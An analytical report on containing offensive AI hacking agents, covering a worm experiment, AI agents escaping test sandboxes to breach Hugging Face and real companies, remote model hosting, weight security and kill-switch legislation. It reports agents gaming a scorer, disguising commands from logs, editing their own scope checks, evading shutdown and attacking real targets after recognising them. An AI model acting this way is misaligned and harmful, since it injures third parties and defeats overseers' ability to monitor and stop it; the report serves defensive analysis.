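The Containment Attestation Service runs on the host. Each copy of the worm must request a permit from it before starting. The service checks that the request comes from an address inside the test network, and it refuses all permits if any of the containment rules has stopped working. Despite its name, it doesn't use the trusted hardware that attestation normally relies on. It is meant to prevent accidents, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop, and Guan and colleagues don't count it as a security boundary.

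The researchers report that containment held throughout, but a review after the experiments found a minor gap in the firewall's rules that could have let a virtual machine send one-way traffic to a few services on the host. They recommend that other experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the scientific results. That seems wise, because so far the evidence that their containment worked comes only from them.

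One faulty run is relevant to kill switches. The researchers had accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. The researchers left this run out of their results.

A stop order for an agent that copies itself has to reach every copy. If each of 20 copies has an independent 95 percent chance of receiving the order, the chance of stopping them all is only about 36 percent (0.95^20). Containment limited the consequences of the researchers' mistake because the second outbreak couldn't leave the laboratory.

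### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but could get software packages from an internal server running the commercial product Artifactory. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, published on 26 August 2026, that it intended this server to reduce the agents' contact with the outside world.

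The package server was the boundary that failed. All the agents could use it, so it connected sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep separate. It could also connect to the internet and had flaws unknown at the time. The worm researchers' proxy did a similar job, but they filled it with saved files and then blocked its internet access. The researchers' rule about privilege levels therefore has to cover every service an agent can use, because an agent that takes over a service gains whatever access that service has.

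METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The agents took login credentials from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

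OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside its research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and someone had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the server, removed a shared password and resumed testing on 7 July |
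| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity on its research systems | Investigated and stopped ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test from running again |

The agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July, at most about a day after testing resumed, and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found, which Hugging Face had already revoked. OpenAI learned this twelve days after the agents reached the internet.

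Staff saw the warnings in June and early July and restarted or continued the test, so better engineering alone wouldn't have solved this problem. No safeguard at OpenAI seems to have ended the attack, either. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended then.

OpenAI took even longer to shut down the model behind most of the attack. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was off, but OpenAI found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. It had missed a copy, as the worm researchers had, even though it owned all the machines.

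METR's account is a useful but limited check on OpenAI's. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the dates in the table come only from OpenAI.

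OpenAI has since required high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, with independent network limits on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services agents can reach. It is also extending a monitoring system that reads the models' written reasoning and their actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is working on stopping tests automatically when nobody responds.

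An automatic shutdown is better placed in OpenAI's test monitoring system than in a monitoring agent on a victim's machine, because the system runs on OpenAI's own equipment and a false alarm would interrupt a test rather than disable a deployed tool. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect when one already knows what it looked like.

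The monitoring system also needs accurate records. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as others, though only on a small scale. The worm researchers had expected a similar problem because their worm could alter the code that logged its actions, so they checked each machine from outside to see whether the worm was there.

### Anthropic's open connection

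OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incident dated from April.

All six runs used a test environment from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the boundary that Anthropic assumed was in place had been missing from the start, rather than failing during the runs.

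The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
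- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers this mainly an operational failure, not a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes how the agents reached the internet, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7's persistence. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, though Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. A closed connection is a much better safeguard than a model that usually stops.

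The open connection went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. Spot checks of transcripts would probably have missed them too. Only one run in 23,500 was affected, so reading 500 transcripts at random would have given about a 2 percent chance of finding one. It would have been far easier to test whether the machines could reach the internet.

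Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor tests continuously and to check its suppliers more rigorously. More broadly, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

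### What containment does against a captor

Good containment makes it less likely that an outsider will come across a hacking agent or anything it has made. OpenAI's agents stored credentials and attack files in an account on an outside service from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI later removed publicly accessible files from it. Anyone could have downloaded Mythos 5's package during the hour it was online. An adversary can therefore obtain useful parts of a tool without access to the laboratory that runs it.

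Somebody else can easily reuse such material, as happened with OpenAI's agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

But containment doesn't protect an agent's weights from theft, so after the attack OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage, removed the other copies and began changing the encryption keys.

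Anyone can already download the model that drove the university's worm, so a thief would want the controlling software. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to that software, which compensated for the small model's lack of knowledge. To protect against capture, they restrict access to the code and left important details out of their paper. Their firewall and proxy are meant to keep the worm from escaping.

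Once an operator deploys an agent on an adversary's network, the rule about privilege levels favors the adversary, because he owns the host. He can use the university's methods to contain the agent while he studies it.

### Permitted targets in commercial testing agents

A company that sells AI testing agents can't keep them in a sealed laboratory, because its customers want to test their real networks. The agent has to reach some machines and leave others alone. The customer typically supplies a list of permitted addresses and domain names, called the scope. How well the list works depends on where the vendor enforces it.

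The simplest place to set a limit is in the agent's instructions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clear instructions may stop an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings, but they offer little protection against prompt injection or an agent that ignores the limit.

The vendor can also have the controlling software check each target against a list before the agent acts. The university's worm had such a check, but the worm edited the list. Even if the agent can't edit the software, it may avoid the check by writing and running its own program.

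A gateway on a separate machine, which blocks traffic to any address outside the scope, is much stronger because the agent can't control it. However, it can't correct a mistake in the scope itself. If a tester had copied the fictional company's web address from Anthropic's exercise into the scope, the gateway would have allowed the attack on the real company. A gateway also can't easily prevent indirect harm. An agent may need access to a public software registry to download its tools, but Mythos 5 uploaded a package to such a registry and harmed systems it had never contacted.

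Vendors' assurances about their own products need careful reading. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both claims are the companies' own assessments, and OpenAI's figure measures how often a model tries to cross a limit, not whether it could. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have taken part.

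A captor could avoid all of these limits by running the agent with his own software on his own network.

### Who should have offensive agents

Zhuo and colleagues, who want defenders to build hacking agents, propose three ways to keep those agents under control:

1. Developers would measure each version's hacking ability and use the result to decide where and how it may run.
2. Offensive agents would work only in audited test networks, with strict isolation and a record of every action that nobody could alter unnoticed.
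3. Developers would use what the offensive agents learned to train separate agents that only find and repair flaws, and would release only those.

Under this plan, someone who stole a released agent would not get the offensive agent or its records of successful attacks. But the plan depends heavily on the test networks, and within six months of its publication, agents from two leading AI companies escaped from theirs. Neither company had met the standard that Zhuo and colleagues set, so the failures are a reason to enforce that standard rather than abandon it.

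It is harder to argue that an agent can be purely defensive, because an agent that diagnoses and repairs flaws needs the same general reasoning and programming ability that Zhuo and colleagues consider dangerous. Someone who captures a defensive agent might therefore be able to retrain it for offense, though this would take some work.

There is also a case for giving many more defenders access to offensive agents. OpenAI argues that organisations should use AI agents to attack their own systems continuously, because networks change quickly and people open gaps by accident. An agent confined to a laboratory can't find a mistake that a hospital's administrator made yesterday. Restricting access also holds attackers back less than it seems to, since the university's worm needed only a model that anyone can download. OpenAI sells AI models and would profit from wider use, but that doesn't make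 its argument wrong.

Zhuo and colleagues respond that defensive agents can spread the benefits without the danger. That is probably true for many known kinds of flaw. But an organisation that wants to know whether an intruder could combine several small weaknesses needs a tool that can try to combine them, and a repair agent is a poor substitute.

The risk of theft depends more on how users access an offensive agent than on how many users there are. Suppose each organisation with its own copy has a 1 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If ten organisations have copies, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10 percent. If 1,000 do, a theft is almost certain. Defenders who use the agent remotely, without receiving its weights, don't add to the number of copies a thief could steal.

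## Keeping the model on the operator's servers

Remote access can also protect an agent that an operator sends into an adversary's network. If the operator keeps the model on his own server, the implant on the victim's machine can't plan an attack by itself and is almost useless once the server stops responding. A captor can delete any check he finds in the implant, but he doesn't control the operator's server, where the important check runs.

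### How one request works

Suppose the agent has just scanned part of a victim's network and needs to choose its next target.

1. The implant sends the scan results to the operator's server, with a credential that identifies this copy.
2. The server checks that the operator hasn't revoked the credential.
3. Controlling software on the server adds the agent's instructions and its memory of earlier steps, and passes everything to the model.
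4. The model chooses a target and a method.
5. The server sends back one command and any tool that the command needs.
6. The implant runs the command, and the cycle starts again.

A captor who controls the victim's machine can watch the implant send results and receive commands, but he can't see the work on the server.

| What was within reach | Before the operator revokes the credential | Afterwards |
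|---|---|---|
| The implant's credential | The captor can send the model his own requests | It no longer works |
| Instructions and addresses stored in the implant | He can read them | He can still read them |
| Commands and tools sent to the machine | He can record them | He keeps his recordings |
| The agent's memory on the server | He may get the model to reveal parts of it | He keeps what he learned |
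| The model's weights | He doesn't get them | He doesn't get them |

The memory is at risk from prompt injection. A captor could send a false report containing an instruction to list the passwords collected so far, and the model might follow it.

The operator's main worry is how long the credential keeps working after capture. If a captor can send 100 requests an hour and the operator takes three days to notice, the captor gets 7,200 answers from a model that may be better at hacking than any he could download. A low request limit would reduce this number. Giving each copy its own credential would let the operator cut off a captured implant without stopping the rest.

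### The espionage campaign of 2025

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best public test of revocation, although nobody captured a tool. The hackers were the operators, and Anthropic could switch off the model they were using.

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). They got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that Claude then surveyed networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, broke in and copied data out, mostly without human guidance. Skilled work that would have taken months took a few days, and some of the intrusions succeeded.

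Anthropic first detected suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The hackers already had access before Anthropic detected them, so they had it for longer than those ten days, but it is unclear how much longer.

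The bans cut off those accounts, and the hackers had no copy of Claude to run themselves. But Anthropic could not retrieve the stolen data or change the passwords the hackers had collected. National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisations, which had to repair the damage themselves, and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. The hackers also kept any software they had built around Claude, and Anthropic warned that other models with similar abilities could be misused in the same way.

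Anthropic also improved its automatic detection of such misuse. Even so, attackers used Claude in a month-long attack on several Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. The attack ended in mass theft of data, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. A host has to detect each new attacker before it can cut them off.

### Malware that calls a hosted model

Some malware contacts a hosted model directly. In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described PromptFlux, an experimental program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, which makes the program harder to recognise. Its developers had written their prompts and Gemini keys into the program, according to Field Effect's *Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on adversaries weaponizing AI tools*. Anyone who captured a copy could have read the prompts and used any key that still worked.

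Particle.news' *Google Reports AI-Powered Malware in the Wild That Morphs Mid-Attack* states that Google revoked PromptFlux's access to Gemini and removed related assets. Existing copies could presumably no longer rewrite themselves. This is weak evidence that revoking access would stop a more determined operator, who could obtain new keys and release new copies.

PromptSteal is a more serious case because Russian military hackers used it against Ukraine. It is disguised as an image generator, but it queries a model hosted on Hugging Face for commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Google called it the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations, and warned that the hackers were using stolen API tokens, the credentials that let a program use an online service.

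Google could not revoke those tokens, because it doesn't run Hugging Face. Public accounts don't make clear whether anyone else revoked them. Revoking them would have stopped the copies that used them, but only until the hackers stole more. The model was also open-source, so the hackers could have run it themselves. Billy Leonard, a technical lead on Google's team, said in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) that this dependence on an open-source model concerned him.

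Companies that host models may have more influence over criminals than the advertising on criminal forums suggests. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers present as an independent model, relies on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Google also described HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write code that downloads and runs a second program. In both cases, the company hosting the model can refuse access.

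A host may also learn about an operation from the requests it receives. Field Effect reported that one hacker gave Gemini a script containing the address of his command server. An operator who rents a model therefore has to trust its host with his secrets as well as his access to the model.

### Restricting the strongest cyber models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that it added another 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June.

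OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. It delayed the model in August, according to *License to Kill* (Dawson, 2026). When the release began in September, OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

These restrictions are meant to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get similar models. They also add credentials that an intruder could steal. If each of the 150 organisations that Anthropic added had an independent 1 percent chance of having a credential stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 78 percent. But Anthropic can revoke a stolen credential, which is impossible with stolen weights.

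Governments can also force a host to withdraw access. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. This effectively disabled both models for every customer. Csernatoni and Pawlak see this as a warning to Europe about relying on American models. Any operator who rents one for an agent faces the same risk, because the agent would have a kill switch that the operator didn't control.

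### When remote hosting fails

Because the agent needs a connection for almost every decision, it would have been useless at Natanz. A victim who blocks all unfamiliar addresses may stop it without knowing it is there. Others can therefore trigger the fail-safe very easily, though doing so doesn't give them the model.

The same traffic can expose the operation. An administrator may notice that an industrial computer has started contacting an AI company, or that it exchanges data with an unfamiliar server after every command. Encryption doesn't hide when the implant is active or which address it contacts. An agent that must stay silent for weeks therefore can't consult a remote model every few minutes.

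Revoking a captor's access to a remote model achieves less if he can switch to an open-weight one. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so his replacement would probably be about half a year behind. That delay helps if defenders use it to repair flaws, but it does less to protect old, unpatched machines, since the university worm took over most of its test network with an open model from the previous year.

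An operator who runs an open model on his own servers avoids bans by model providers and keeps his requests private from them. He can also still stop responding to requests from a captured implant. However, open models are a few months behind the best closed models, and a captor who learns which model he uses can download it.

### Guarding the weights on the server

Hosting the model remotely moves the most valuable target, its weights, from the victim's machine to the operator's server, where the operator has to protect them from theft.

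RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Security Level 4 (SL4) should withstand the standard operations of leading state hacking groups. Security Level 5 (SL5) should withstand their top-priority operations, on which a state might spend years and enormous sums. RAND identified several measures as critical to reaching these levels:

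- Physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.
- Special hardware that lets users query a model but never releases its weights.
- Completely isolated networks for training, research and other work that needs closer access to the weights.

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A server limited to sending 100 kilobytes a second could still deliver about sixteen 1,000-word answers every second, but copying out the 810-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about 94 days. An intruder would have to go unnoticed for that long or find another way to get the weights out.

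SL5 is hard to achieve for an agent in constant use, because the agent's server has to accept data from machines that an adversary may control, and that data can contain anything the adversary chooses. The operator can place a separate computer between the implants and the model, and let only short text messages through. But that computer and the software that reads the messages may have flaws, as the package server did in OpenAI's test.

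RAND expected reaching SL5 to require help from national security agencies. These agencies have the necessary experience, but involving them can also create more copies of the model to protect. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make AI models and related products available on classified systems, and in June reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations, according to Just Security. If a company installs a model on an agency's own servers, both sites need the same protection, because a thief will choose the weaker one.

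### The AI Kill Switch Act

A host can revoke access only if it has kept the ability to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would legally require the largest American AI companies to keep that ability. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The Act covers AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Act exempts systems for personal, academic or non-commercial use only. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

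Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, suspend particular accounts, end all user access and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The government would not get a switch of its own. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, it would order the company to act. The Secretary could issue such an order after determining that one of these things had happened:

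- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by obtaining its own weights without permission.

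A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider and then go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Breaking the emergency rules could cost up to $20 million a day.

The Act excludes incidents during structured testing, which could be a serious gap. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the attack falls outside the Act. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain why it fits the case so poorly. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a direct response to the attack.

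An order under the Act could disable a captured implant that relied on a covered company's model. The order would bind only the company, so it could not stop a captor who had the weights and ran them on his own computers. The list of incidents doesn't include theft by an outsider. The Act also wouldn't apply to an intelligence agency that runs its own agent and doesn't sell access to it.

Nairametrics quotes Lieu's main argument that AI companies currently have no legal obligation to keep a way of shutting down their own systems. OpenAI was slow to find every running version of its model after the Hugging Face attack, which supports his argument. Moran argues that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* lists ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the supporters.

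Dawson, an analyst at a market research firm, doubts that a kill switch is enough. She points out that OpenAI's agents continued to exceed their limits after it revoked their access. She also fears that a government could use shutdown orders against political opponents, or cut off a service on which other countries depend. The list of incidents limits the government somewhat, but "a goal that its developer didn't intend" could describe many ordinary malfunctions. Her worry about other countries seems justified, given what the export-control directive did without any new law.

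The US House of Representatives has not passed the bill, which its records list as H.R. 9917 with the status "introduced". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House was about to break until after the midterm elections, making early action unlikely. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

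A separate Senate bill has also stalled. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a kill switch and let the companies control its use. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection applies less to the House bill, which covers only very expensive systems with large revenues.

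### The US programme for private companies

While Congress debated how to stop AI systems, the White House opened offensive hacking to more companies. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), creating a programme in which American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy their systems on the government's behalf.

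The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security each appoint a director. The directors must review every operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The government vets the companies, reviews their participation every year, and may require each to put up at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approved limits, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, must stop and report the breach immediately.

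These controls apply to people and companies, and the memorandum doesn't require any fail-safe in the tools. Just Security notes that it doesn't exclude AI agents either. *AI-Cyber Operations* therefore recommends testing agents on realistic ranges, monitoring them in real time, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and including a mechanism to restrict or stop them. These measures suit an agent that acts in ways its operator didn't intend. To guard against an adversary capturing the agent, the operator also needs to keep its weights and spare tools off the victim's machine.

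Under the programme, the directors could in principle authorise a company to break into a criminal gang's servers and delete a stolen copy. That would work only if investigators found every copy, including any the gang kept offline. The programme could not target a copy held by a foreign government. The memorandum forbids operations only against groups that are part of a government or operate wholly under its direction, and officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes this exclusion too broadly, stating that it covers any state-associated group.

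CSIS supports the idea because companies can add speed and scale to fighting ransomware gangs and scammers, and because smaller firms might bring new skills. It suggests starting with a limited pilot, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency. It also wants Congress to protect participants from legal liability, since American law criminalises unauthorised computer access. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of the largest companies will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks.

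Other critics warn about escalation and mistaken attribution, Coker (2026) reported in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*. Coker also reported that Nick Carr, who led Microsoft's intelligence work on ransomware, said few organisations can repeatedly identify criminal hackers correctly. This objection is strong because even a perfectly secure agent does harm if its operator sends it to the wrong network.

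The directors had until 11 October to write the programme's operating procedures, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026). No public version has appeared, and parts may stay secret because the memorandum has a classified annex. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) reported that the same coordination centre opened a unit in November that helps companies block payments to scammers and take down the scammers' websites. That unit is separate from the hacking programme.

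The procedures will have to set standards for participants' facilities and staff, and these may affect the risk of capture more than anything built into the tools. Peter Williams's thefts cost Trenchant $35 million, so a $1 million bond would add little to a company's incentive to guard against an insider like him. Requiring companies to run agents from a guarded government server would protect the weights better, as long as no single employee could copy them.
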